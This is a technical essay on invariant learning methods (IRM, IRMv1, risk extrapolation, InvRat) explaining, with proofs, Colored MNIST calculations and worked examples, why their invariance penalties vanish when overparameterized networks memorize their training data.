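# Why invariance penalties vanish when overparameterized networks memorize their training data

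## Environments, invariance penalties and networks that can fit anything

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with models that keep working when the data change. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs match known answers, called labels. Most training methods assume that new data will come from the same source as the training data. Invariant learning instead uses data from several sources, such as different hospitals or camera sites, and uses the differences between them to find patterns that should hold elsewhere. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, observe that methods built on this idea behave very differently in practice, in ways that are hard to predict from their formulas.

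Many of these methods add to the training objective a penalty that grows as the model departs from some form of invariance across the sources. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, noise included, and the penalty is then zero whether or not the network relies on patterns that will not hold in new sources. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) cites several experimental papers in which common penalties proved ineffective for such networks.

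### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Someone trains a network to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. A network that does this misclassifies a picture of a cow on a beach.

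The shape of the animal is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every place. The background is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes from place to place. An environment is one of several sources of training data that share the task but differ in some of the correlations between features and labels. For example, 80% of the cow pictures might show pasture in one country and 90% in another. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but the difference in its strength shows that it is spurious.

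Ordinary training discards this evidence. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the examples from all environments and minimizes the average loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are. Using grass as a cue lowers the average loss, so a model trained with ERM learns to use it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that researchers commonly shuffle their data before training, which erases the record of where each example came from.

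A small regression problem from the same paper gives a numerical example. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, equal to X₁ plus noise of variance σ². Y produces an effect X₂, equal to Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone has coefficient 1 in both environments. The best prediction from X₁ and X₂ together gives them weights 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. X₂ is the more informative variable in both, so ERM gives it a large weight. But no single pair of weights is best in both environments, and in a new environment with small σ² the large weight on X₂ would be a mistake.

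### Invariant risk minimization as a two-level problem

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns that observation into a training objective. It splits the network into a feature extractor Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. Write Rᵉ for the expected loss, or risk, in environment e. IRM then solves

minimize over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

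The upper-level objective is accurate prediction overall. The lower level requires per-environment optimality, meaning that, given these features, no change to the classifier would lower the loss in any single environment.

If Φ keeps the background, the best classifier gives grass more weight in the 90% country than in the 80% country. A shared classifier has to compromise, and adjusting it for either country would reduce the loss there. The condition therefore fails, which shows that the background is spurious. If Φ keeps only the animal's shape, the same classifier is best in both countries and the condition holds. For the usual losses, the best classifier predicts the average label given the features, so the condition amounts to requiring that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] be equal across environments for every feature value h that they share.

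Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, describe invariance in terms of confidence. A model that is overconfident by 0.1 in every environment counts as invariant because its scores mean the same thing everywhere, while a model whose confidence is accurate in one hospital and inflated in the next does not. The condition compares environments and doesn't measure how good the predictions are. A model that ignores its input can satisfy it perfectly, which is why IRM also needs the upper level.

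### The penalties that stand in for the condition

The two-level problem is hard to solve, since every constraint contains an optimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. They noticed that the extractor can absorb any rescaling of the classifier, so they fixed the classifier at the number w = 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · [dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1]² }

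The weight λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. The derivative measures how the loss in environment e changes when all the network's outputs are multiplied by the same number, slightly above or below one. If either change lowers the loss, the outputs are too small or too large for that environment, and the penalty is positive. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines the penalty more generally, as the squared gradient with respect to all the classifier's parameters.

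Risk extrapolation (REx) drops the classifier and compares the losses directly. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, give as their preferred form

minimize over f: Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β · Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f))

where f is the whole network and m the number of environments. A network that relies on grass does better where grass is the more dependable clue, so its losses differ and the variance is positive. Training under this penalty may deliberately raise the loss in the easiest environment. That can be a fault, as Krueger and colleagues concede: if one hospital simply has noisier labels, demanding equal losses forces equally bad predictions on everyone.

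Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, took a third route with InvRat, a method for picking out the words in a text that justify a prediction. One module selects the words. Two predictors then guess the label from the selection, and only one of them also receives the identity of the environment. If the selected features are invariant, knowing the environment adds nothing and the two predictors do equally well. With L(shared) and L(specific) for the lowest losses the two can reach, the selecting module minimizes

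L(shared) + λ · h(L(shared) − L(specific))

where h is an increasing function, for instance h(t) = t. In their example the texts are beer reviews, the label is whether the reviewer liked the smell, and the environments are brands. Praise for the taste also predicts a good score for smell, but how well it does so varies by brand, and the gap between the losses reveals this.

### Two versions of every quantity

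Each of the losses and penalties above has a population version, which is an expectation over all the data an environment could produce, and an empirical version, which is an average over the finite training set. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the distinction for error rates. The true risk is the probability of misclassifying a fresh example, the empirical error is the share of training examples the model gets wrong, and the generalization gap is the difference between them.

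The reasons for expecting IRM to work concern the population version of the penalty, but a training run computes the empirical version. IRMv1's implementation estimates the squared derivative by multiplying derivatives from two random batches. This estimate would be correct on average for the population if every batch contained new examples. But training reuses the same examples, and the network comes to depend on them. From then on, the estimate tracks the penalty on the training set.

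These methods can fail even with unlimited data. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) built a problem with two binary features, one that disagrees with the label 10% of the time everywhere and one that disagrees 20% or 25% of the time in training and 90% in testing. With exact population losses, the scalar-classifier form of IRM reached a test loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for full IRM. The scalar form checks only whether rescaling would help, which is a weaker test than checking every possible classifier.

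Finite data can make the invariance penalty too high or too low. Kamath and colleagues point out that a predictor that is invariant in the population may by chance look slightly non-invariant on a sample. Memorization causes the opposite error, in which a network has zero penalty on the training set but a large penalty in the population. Proving this requires little beyond the definitions.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

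A network is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit any labelling of its training examples. It interpolates the training data when it classifies every training example according to its label. This doesn't require zero loss, because with the cross-entropy loss common in classification, a network can classify every example correctly and still have a small positive loss. A network can interpolate by memorizing, which means fitting individual labels, including wrong ones, through details peculiar to single examples.

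*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made it widely known that real networks can fit arbitrary training data. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, so the images no longer predicted the labels. A network of about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would achieve. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with a million images and a thousand classes, a network fitted 95.20% of random labels without retuning. Networks could also fit the training labels when the images were replaced with random noise.

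The cases where Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels matter more for invariance. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and test performance declined gradually as the noise increased. So a single network can learn the real pattern in the clean labels while memorizing the noisy ones. The paper also shows by construction that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For 50,000 examples, that is 100,000 parameters plus d, a small network by current standards.

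Arjovsky and colleagues cite this work. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two students, who worry that overparameterized networks favour simple solutions and that spurious features are often the simple ones. The students conclude that invariance might help with overparameterization. For it to help, the penalty must stay informative while the network fits its training data.

### Colored MNIST and its ceilings

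Most experiments on this question use Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other, and flipped each label at random with probability 25%. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the resulting label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The digit is the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one. The usual training set has 50,000 images.

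We can calculate the best accuracy attainable from each feature because the recipe is explicit. A predictor that uses only the digit is right at most 75% of the time in every environment, since 25% of the labels are flipped. One that uses only colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, an average of 85%, and 10% of the time in testing.

Using both digit and colour gives no higher training accuracy than using colour alone. When the two conflict, the digit alone gives odds of 3 to 1 for its class, while colour alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in one environment and 4 to 1 in the other. The best guess therefore follows colour in both environments, and training accuracy cannot exceed 85%, even for a predictor that knows which environment it is in. In a simplified two-bit version of the task, Kamath and colleagues confirm that the best predictor for the pooled environments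 decides by colour and is wrong 90% of the time once the correlation reverses.

In the same abstraction, the penalties work as intended on the population. Suppose the label, digit class and colour are each coded as +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best pooled predictor from colour alone is 0.7 times the colour, and the best from the digit alone is 0.5 times the digit class.

| Predictor | Loss, 90% environment | Loss, 80% environment | IRMv1 penalty | REx penalty | InvRat penalty |
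|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 0.185 | 0.325 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 | 0.005 |
| Digit only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three penalties are higher for colour than for the digit, but they are small compared with the losses, which total 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for the digit. The digit predictor therefore has a lower penalized loss than the colour predictor only when λ in IRMv1 exceeds roughly 25, or β in REx exceeds roughly 50.

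The 85% ceiling also makes memorization detectable. The label flips were random, so once digit and colour are known, nothing else in an image helps predict its label. Apart from sampling variation, which is a fraction of a percentage point with 50,000 images, a network can exceed 85% training accuracy only by fitting individual labels. The ERM network in the original paper had 87.4% training accuracy and 17.1% test accuracy, so it had already begun to memorize. With only 10,000 training images and no other regularization, Lin and colleagues trained a network with IRMv1 that reached 95.21% training accuracy and 21.84% test accuracy. Its training accuracy exceeded even the 90% that colour alone achieves in the environment where it is more predictive. A network that interpolated the whole training set would have 100% training accuracy, but its accuracy on new images from the same two environments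 could not exceed 85%.

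## Why a perfect fit satisfies every invariance condition

The IRM problem requires a model to predict well and to satisfy per-environment optimality. Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether a non-invariant predictor could meet both requirements, and left the question for future work. Lin and colleagues showed that one can on a finite training set, because every model with zero training loss meets both, whatever features it uses.

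### The premises and the proof

Let R̂ᵉ be the empirical version of the risk Rᵉ. Lin and colleagues assume finitely many training environments, each with finitely many examples, and enough capacity that a single choice of Φ and w gives R̂ᵉ(w∘Φ) = 0 in every training environment. Their loss is never negative. The same R̂ᵉ appears in the objective and in the invariance condition, so the penalty depends on exactly the examples that the model is fitting. The argument requires this, although they don't list it as an assumption.

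They call the set of all zero-loss models the overfitting region, Ω. In Proposition 1, they prove that every model in Ω solves the IRM problem and that IRM reduces to ERM in this region. The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any model in Ω, with features Φ̄ and classifier w̄. Its loss R̂ᵉ(w̄∘Φ̄) is zero in every training environment.
2. Keep the features and substitute any other classifier w. Because the loss is never negative, R̂ᵉ(w∘Φ̄) ≥ 0 = R̂ᵉ(w̄∘Φ̄). So w̄ is a best classifier in every environment, and the constraint holds.
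3. The losses of this model sum to zero. No model has a lower sum, so this one solves the IRM problem.
4. A model outside Ω has a positive loss in at least one environment. Its sum is above zero, so it cannot be a solution even if it satisfies the constraint.

ERM minimizes the same sum without the constraint, and its minimizers are also exactly the models in Ω, so the constraint excludes none of them. This holds no matter what Φ̄ encodes, whether it is the animal's shape, the grass, or a scratch on the lens that identifies one photograph.

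### The same result for IRMv1, REx and InvRat

A perfect fit also makes the practical penalties zero. For IRMv1, suppose the gradient of some environment's loss with respect to the classifier were a nonzero vector g at a perfect fit. Moving the classifier by −tg, for a small positive t, would then lower the loss from zero by about t‖g‖². The loss can't be negative, so the gradient must be zero. With squared error, the derivative in IRMv1 is the average of 2 · (prediction − label) · prediction, which is zero because the prediction equals the label for every training example.

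This corollary also requires the loss to be differentiable. The absolute error |prediction − label| is not differentiable at a perfect fit, because the loss rises equally fast whether the outputs are scaled slightly up or down. Close to a perfect fit, the derivative exists but need not be small, because it depends on the signs of the errors and not on their sizes.

For REx, when all the losses are zero, so is their variance. For InvRat, if the lowest loss without knowledge of the environment is zero, knowing the environment cannot lower it, so the gap between the two losses is zero. In all three cases, the loss and the penalty are both at their minimum, so a zero-loss model is optimal for every penalty weight.

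### Dropping the premises one at a time

The proof doesn't use the premise that the data is finite. Its only role is to make the capacity premise plausible. In Colored MNIST, for example, the random label flips would keep any model from reaching zero loss on unlimited data, so Ω would be empty and the penalty need not vanish.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) gives guarantees for IRM when the training set is large relative to the model's capacity. In that case, a model whose IRM penalty stays below a tolerance ε is within about √ε of the ideal invariant solution. The analysis relies on a minimum gap between the penalty and ε, so that sampling error doesn't put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. In one of the paper's regression tests, IRM's error fell from 1.13 with 50 samples to 0.58 with 2,000, while ERM's fell from 1.81 to 0.74. Such guarantees require the penalty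 on the sample to be close to the penalty in the population, and memorization prevents this.

Even unlimited data would not make every nonlinear model safe. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a predictor that matches the best invariant predictor on all but an exponentially small fraction of the training data, and matches the ERM solution on the rest. In sufficiently different environments it behaves like the ERM solution, and it does much worse than chance if the spurious correlation reverses. Lin and colleagues object that this construction needs a function that jumps at the edge of the region where the data are dense, and that it is hard to know whether real networks resemble it. Their own argument assumes zero training loss, which anyone can check.

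Zero loss is not a fault in itself. If the input fully determines the label, the ideal invariant predictor also has zero loss in every environment. The students in Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue conclude that training to zero error then makes sense even for invariance, given data from many environments. However, the penalty provides no information once the loss is zero.

Whether a network can fit its training data perfectly depends on its capacity. In *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, Chen and Moore (2025) study when a network can reach exactly zero squared loss. A network with fewer parameters than there are output values in the training set generally cannot reach zero loss unless the data have special structure, such as tight clusters. A network whose input size exceeds the number of examples, and whose hidden layers are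 as wide as its input, can reach zero loss for generic data, and Chen and Moore construct the weights explicitly.

The IRMv1 penalty can vanish even when the network cannot memorize all of its training data. For example, one hospital might supply 100 scans and another 100,000, with the network able to memorize only the smaller set. Fitting those 100 scans exactly makes the first hospital's gradient zero. The network can then use whatever mixture of invariant and spurious features predicts best at the second hospital, which makes that gradient zero too. The penalty vanishes because the network no longer has to find features that work at both hospitals. The REx penalty would still be positive, because the loss is zero at one hospital but not at the other.

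Step 2 of the argument fails if the loss can go below zero. The loss does so when a model predicts a continuous label with a Gaussian distribution and also learns the distribution's width. Once the centre is exactly right, narrowing the distribution lowers the negative log-likelihood without limit. No classifier is optimal in this case, so a perfect fit satisfies no optimality condition.

The proof also works when the lowest possible loss is positive. With softened labels, such as 90% cow and 10% camel, the cross-entropy cannot fall below 0.325. A network that outputs exactly 90% for the labelled class on every training example attains that minimum in every environment, so the proof works with 0.325 in place of zero. For the REx penalty to vanish too, the minimum must be the same in all environments. If only one hospital's data contain identical scans with contradictory labels, that hospital's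 lowest possible loss is positive. A model that attains the minimum in every hospital then has no IRMv1 penalty but a positive REx penalty.

The remaining premise is that the loss and the penalty use the same examples. It is needed because a network that fits one set of examples perfectly can still have nonzero losses and gradients on another. Wald and colleagues therefore recommend imposing invariance on held-out data.

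### A calculation with four examples

A small example with squared loss shows how the objective ranks particular models. Two environments each have two training examples, one with the invariant feature s = +1 and one with s = −1. The label is s plus noise, and the labels happen to be 1.2 and −1.2 in the first environment and 0.9 and −0.9 in the second.

The predictor f = s is the right one, since the noise averages to zero in the population. Its loss is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04 in the first environment and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 in the second. The IRMv1 derivatives are 2 · (1 − 1.2) · 1 = −0.4 and 2 · (1 − 0.9) · 1 = 0.2, so the penalty is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. This penalty comes entirely from the noise. No nonzero multiple of s removes it, because the loss is lowest at a coefficient of 1.2 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second.

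Now suppose the data also contain a spurious feature z, also +1 or −1, that agrees with s 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second. Suppose it agrees in all four training examples, which happens about half the time. Each example also has a feature that no other example shares, such as a particular pattern of pixel noise. The memorizing model predicts z plus a correction triggered by each example's unique feature. The corrections are +0.2 and −0.2 in the first environment, and −0.1 and +0.1 in the second. The model's predictions equal the labels, so its losses and derivatives are all zero. If z had disagreed with s in one of the examples, the correction for that example would be about 2 in size, and the fit would still be perfect.

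New examples contain none of the four identifying features, so the model's prediction for them is just z. In an environment where z is always the opposite of s, the model's expected squared error is 4 plus the noise variance, while that of f = s is only the noise variance.

The table compares these two predictors with a model that always predicts zero and with a second memorizer that adds corrections to s instead of z. The objective is the total training loss plus λ times the training penalty.

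| Predictor | Training loss | Training penalty | Objective, λ = 1 | Objective, λ = 100 | Population penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20.05 | 0 |
| Always zero | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Spurious feature plus corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Invariant feature plus corrections | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the population, the penalty is 0 for f = s and 0.80 for the spurious memorizer, so it favors f = s. The order reverses on the training set, where the penalty is 0.20 for f = s and 0 for the memorizer. The training objective for f = s exceeds the memorizer's by 0.05 + 0.20λ, so raising λ in response to poor results in new environments makes the invariant predictor less attractive relative to the memorizer. Once λ exceeds 11, even the model that always predicts zero has a lower training objective than f = s.

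The other two penalties are also higher for f = s than for the memorizer, for which both are zero. The variance of the two losses of f = s is 0.000225. For InvRat, the best shared multiple of s is 1.05s, with a total loss of 0.045. Predictors given the environment can fit the labels exactly, so the gap is 0.045.

This memorizer may look contrived. Wald and colleagues observe that, with unlimited capacity, adding special cases for the training points can make any classifier interpolate. They regard this as a pathology and exclude it from their theorem by requiring a positive margin. The next result uses an ordinary linear model with no special cases.

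### More features than examples

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider linear regression with two training environments of n₁ and n₂ examples. The input has three blocks of features. The label is a weighted sum of the d_inv invariant features plus noise, with the same weights in both environments. The label generates the d_s spurious features, with added noise whose strength depends on the environment. The d_r random features are pure noise, included because a very large model has many features that carry no information about the label.

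In this model Φ is a list of zeros and ones that selects features, and a weight vector v combines the selected ones. Write L̂(Φ) for the lowest penalized training loss that any v achieves with the selection Φ. IRM can be relied on to find the invariant features only if L̂(Φ_inv) is strictly lower than L̂(Φ) for every other selection. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that this fails:

if d_inv + d_s + d_r > n₁ + n₂, then L̂(Φ_all) = 0 ≤ L̂(Φ_inv)

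where Φ_all selects everything. Corollary 1 is worse for IRM:

if d_s + d_r > n₁ + n₂, then L̂(Φ_sr) = 0 ≤ L̂(Φ_inv)

where Φ_sr selects only spurious and random features and omits every invariant one.

Both results come from counting equations. Fitting n₁ + n₂ labels exactly means solving n₁ + n₂ linear equations, which generally have an exact solution when there are more weights than equations. With 100 patients from each of two hospitals and 1,000 irrelevant measurements per patient, there are 200 equations in 1,000 unknowns. Some weighted sum of the irrelevant measurements reproduces all 200 labels, and its loss and penalty are zero.

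As Chen and Moore explain, a linear model can fit every possible set of labels only if the data matrix has full rank. Here, that means no example's features are a weighted sum of the other examples' features. Two identical inputs with different labels would violate this condition. With enough continuous random noise among the features, it holds with probability one.

The inequality with L̂(Φ_inv) is not strict. If there are fewer invariant features than examples, noisy labels almost always prevent an exact fit, so L̂(Φ_inv) is positive and the wrong selection has the lower objective. If the invariant features also outnumber the examples, all of these selections reach zero and the objective cannot distinguish them.

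Zhou and colleagues use a slightly different penalty in their proof, the amount by which each environment's loss would fall if that environment could choose its own weights. The IRMv1 penalty is a first-order approximation to this amount. One gradient step of size η lowers the loss by about η times the squared gradient, so the squared gradient measures how much the loss can still improve. At a perfect fit the loss cannot improve, so both penalties are zero.

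Arjovsky and colleagues showed that a linear predictor v is invariant in the IRM sense exactly when v is perpendicular to the gradient of every environment's loss at v. Each environment's condition normally restricts v to a surface with one dimension fewer than the space, so more environments mean more restrictions. At a perfect fit, every gradient is the zero vector, which is perpendicular to every vector, so every perfect fit satisfies every environment's condition. The perfect fits form a flat set of dimension d − n, where d is the number of features and n is the total number of examples.

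Proposition 1 of Zhou and colleagues places no condition on the environments, and they conclude that no structure of environments can rescue IRM while the model is overparameterized. A new environment still helps if it brings enough examples to outnumber the features, but until then its difference from the other environments contributes nothing. By contrast, when losses are expectations over the population, additional environments are the main source of information about invariance. In the two-feature problem of Kamath and colleagues, any two training environments are enough to recover all the invariant predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues proved for linear models that invariance across enough sufficiently different environments implies invariance across all of them.

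The same reasoning applies to an example in Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue. The students imagine n examples with 2n input features. The label is an exact linear function of the causes X₁, and the effects X₂ depend on the label with a strength that varies tenfold between environments. The students expect ordinary training to use X₂ and hope that an invariance method would discard it. But if X₁ has n features and its data have full rank, then for any weights on X₂, some choice of weights on X₁ fits the remaining error exactly. Every choice of weights on X₂ is therefore part of some perfect fit with zero penalty, so the penalty does not favor setting them to zero.

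Du and Banerjee, in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, prove the same failure in a more general version of this model, where spurious features differ in how strongly they correlate with the label. Their result covers any set of features larger than the total number of examples. It holds in the more general model because it depends on the number of features, not on how the data arose.

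### Penalties that must vanish and penalties that need not

The argument applies to any penalty that depends on the training data only through quantities that a perfect fit makes equal across environments. Losses and gradients are such quantities. So are training error rates, which are all zero once the model interpolates, even if its loss is not zero. Wald and colleagues discuss a fairness criterion that requires equal false negative rates across groups, where the false negative rate is the share of positive examples that the model misses. A model that classifies every training example correctly misses none in any group, so the rates are equal on the training set even if they differ widely on new data.

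Other methods compare the distribution of the network's internal features across environments. CORAL matches the features' averages and covariances, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) compares whole distributions using a measure of similarity between examples. A perfect fit constrains the predictions but not the features, so the features from one hospital can be more spread out than those from another even when every prediction is correct.

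| What the penalty compares across environments | Example | Value on the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | REx | 0 at zero loss |
| Gradients with respect to the classifier | IRMv1 | 0 at zero loss, if the loss is differentiable |
| Loss with and without knowledge of the environment | InvRat | 0 at zero loss |
| Error rates | Equal false negative rates | 0 at interpolation |
| Distributions of features | CORAL, MMD | Can stay positive |

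An invariance penalty can stay positive when a model memorizes its training data, as the four-example problem shows. Suppose the model's output is its only feature and the penalty, similar to CORAL's, is the squared difference between the two environments' output variances. Both memorizers output the labels, whose variances are 1.44 and 0.81, so their penalty is about 0.40. The outputs of f = s have variance 1 in both environments, so its penalty is zero, and with any penalty weight above about 0.13 the objective is lower for f = s than for either memorizer. But f = z also outputs +1 and −1 in each environment, and it has the same training loss as f = s and the same penalty of zero. The penalty therefore discourages memorization here but doesn't distinguish the spurious feature from the invariant one.

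Matching feature distributions across environments is a different requirement from invariance as IRM defines it. In Arjovsky and colleagues' regression example, the true cause has a different variance in each environment, so a matching penalty would penalize the feature the model should use. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the related objection that matching feature distributions also forces the model to predict each label equally often in every environment, which is a mistake if a disease is more common in one hospital.

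A penalty on differences between feature distributions can also fall to zero. If two environments have the same mix of labels, a network can memorize the training set and use features that encode only the memorized label, so the feature distributions match exactly. Wald and colleagues trained linear classifiers with CORAL and MMD in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from another. As the number of features grew, these models also reached perfect training accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst spurious correlation became about the same as ERM's.

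### A tie among zero-loss models

By Proposition 1, the invariance penalty doesn't distinguish between models with zero loss, so exactly the same models minimize the IRM and ERM objectives. Lin and colleagues add that such a model may behave arbitrarily badly in a new environment. But the proposition is about the objective, and it doesn't imply that training must pick a spurious model. The models in the last two rows of the four-example table have the same objective value for every λ, and one of them predicts as well as possible on new data.

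The claim that IRM degenerates to ERM is therefore about their sets of solutions, not their training runs. Early in training, the losses are large and the penalty has a nonzero gradient, which can steer the network towards a different zero-loss model from the one ERM would reach. Chen and Moore also caution that gradient descent may fail to find a zero-loss solution even when they can construct one, and that extra depth can make the search harder.

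Training usually includes other terms, a common one being weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. It therefore ranks zero-loss models by the size of their parameters, regardless of invariance. In the students' example, using the causes requires weights of around a million, while using the effects requires weights of around a millionth or less, so weight decay would favour the effects.

A network can also classify every training example correctly and still have loss left to reduce. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites an experiment on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. The researchers minimized the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and this improved accuracy on rare groups even when the network classified every training image correctly. If the training loss had been zero, the worst group's loss would have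 been zero too, and the method would have had nothing to reduce.

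## Nearly perfect fit and the solution that training picks

The zero-loss proof does not strictly apply to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. A network with finite outputs never assigns probability 1 to the correct label, so its cross-entropy stays above zero and the overfitting region Ω is empty. If the invariance penalty could stay large when the loss was small but nonzero, the argument would be of little relevance to real training.

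### Bounds for a small loss

Lin and colleagues extend the REx result from zero loss to losses between 0 and a small number ε in every environment. The variance of the losses is at most the average of their squares, so the REx penalty is at most ε². This bound can be tightened to ε²/4, because numbers between 0 and ε vary most when half of them are 0 and half are ε. With a penalty weight of β, the weighted penalty is then at most βε²/4, which is smaller than ε once ε falls below 4/β. A larger weight lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it. For the weight of 10,000 that Lin and colleagues used in all their experiments, the threshold is a loss of 0.0004.

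For IRMv1, a similar bound holds if the gradient cannot change too abruptly. A loss is L-smooth in the classifier if moving the classifier by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L·d. Let g be the gradient of one environment's loss. Moving the classifier by −g/L lowers that loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2L). The loss was at most ε before the move and can't be negative after it, so

‖g‖²/(2L) ≤ ε, and therefore ‖g‖² ≤ 2Lε.

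The bound can hold with equality. In the four-example problem, the invariant predictor f = s had losses of 0.04 and 0.01. With squared error and a scalar classifier, L is twice the average squared output, so L = 2 here. The bounds are therefore 0.16 and 0.04, which equal the predictor's penalties.

L changes during training because it grows with the size of the logits, the network's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. For cross-entropy with two classes and a scalar classifier, L can be as large as a quarter of the average squared logit. A network that already classifies its training data correctly lowers its cross-entropy further by enlarging its logits, so L rises as ε falls. Whether the penalty vanishes depends on which changes faster.

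### The logistic loss at different margins

With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t)), where the margin t is the label (+1 or −1) times the logit. The margin is positive when the network is right. Suppose every training example has the same margin t. Multiplying all the logits by w and differentiating the loss with respect to w at w = 1 gives −t·σ(−t), where σ(−t) = 1/(1 + e^t) is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. The IRMv1 penalty in each environment is the square of this derivative, (t·σ(−t))².

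| Margin t | Loss | Penalty | Penalty × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.28 | 0.245 | 0.078 | 775 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.057 | 568 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

At a margin of 2, the network already classifies every training example correctly, but the weighted penalty is 568. Interpolation alone therefore doesn't make the IRMv1 penalty vanish; the network must also be confident. As the margin t grows, σ(−t) shrinks exponentially, so tσ(−t) goes to zero and so does the penalty.

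The penalty is also zero at t = 0, where the network gives both labels equal probability, and it peaks near t = 1.28. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by favoring neither label or by becoming confident. At t = 10 the weighted penalty is still about 45 times the loss, so it can influence training. But above t = 1.28 the penalty and the loss both fall as the margin rises, so a large penalty weight pushes the network to become more confident in the labels it has memorized.

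An accurate invariant predictor also has zero penalty, but because its examples' contributions to the derivative cancel. In Colored MNIST, the best predictor from the digit alone gives its preferred class a probability of 75%, a logit of log 3, or about 1.10. Its margin is +1.10 on the 75% of examples whose labels are intact and −1.10 on the 25% whose labels are flipped. The first group contributes −0.75 × 1.10 × 0.25 to the derivative, and the second contributes +0.25 × 1.10 × 0.75. The contributions don't cancel for the best predictor from colour alone on the pooled environments, and its penalty is about 0.0075 in each environment.

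A memorizing network has no misclassified training examples to produce this cancellation, but its penalty is still lower than the colour predictor's once all its margins exceed 3.75. Its loss is then below 0.024, compared with 0.562 for the digit predictor. It can have this loss and penalty while relying on colour for every new image.

### The maximum-margin limit

These bounds show that many models have almost no penalty, but they don't determine which one training finds. Linear classifiers are the easiest case to analyse. Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some weight vector classifies every example correctly. Doubling that vector doubles every margin and leaves every classification unchanged, so only its direction matters. The maximum-margin classifier is the weight vector of length one whose smallest margin on the training data is as large as possible.

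Wald and colleagues prove that IRMv1 leads to the maximum-margin classifier when weight decay is very weak. They add λ₂ times the squared length of the weights to the IRMv1 objective and let λ₂ approach zero. For losses that decay exponentially, such as the logistic loss, any direction to which the best solutions converge is a maximum-margin direction. This holds for every fixed coefficient on the invariance penalty. A coefficient of zero gives the ERM objective, so IRMv1 and ERM have the same limit.

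As weight decay weakens, the weights of the best solution grow without limit, because only unbounded margins bring the loss to zero. Suppose two weight directions have smallest margins of 1 and 0.9 at length one. At length 20, the losses on their worst examples are about e^(−20) and e^(−18), so the second is about 7 times the first. At length 100, it is about 22,000 times the first. The direction with the larger margin eventually has the lower total loss, however many examples the other one fits better. The penalty is roughly the square of the margin times the loss, so for long weight vectors it is also lower for the direction with the larger margin. A direction therefore cannot be the limit as weight decay weakens if another direction has a larger margin.

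We can calculate the consequence for spurious features in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. We keep the +1 and −1 coding and, as in the four-example problem, give each training example its own feature, here with value 1. The maximum-margin classifier corresponds to the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. If the digit has weight a and colour has weight b, each example's own feature must supply whatever part of the margin these two do not. With many examples, the weights on these individual features account for almost all of the vector's squared length.

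| Shared features used | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Squared length per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Digit | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Colour | 0 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

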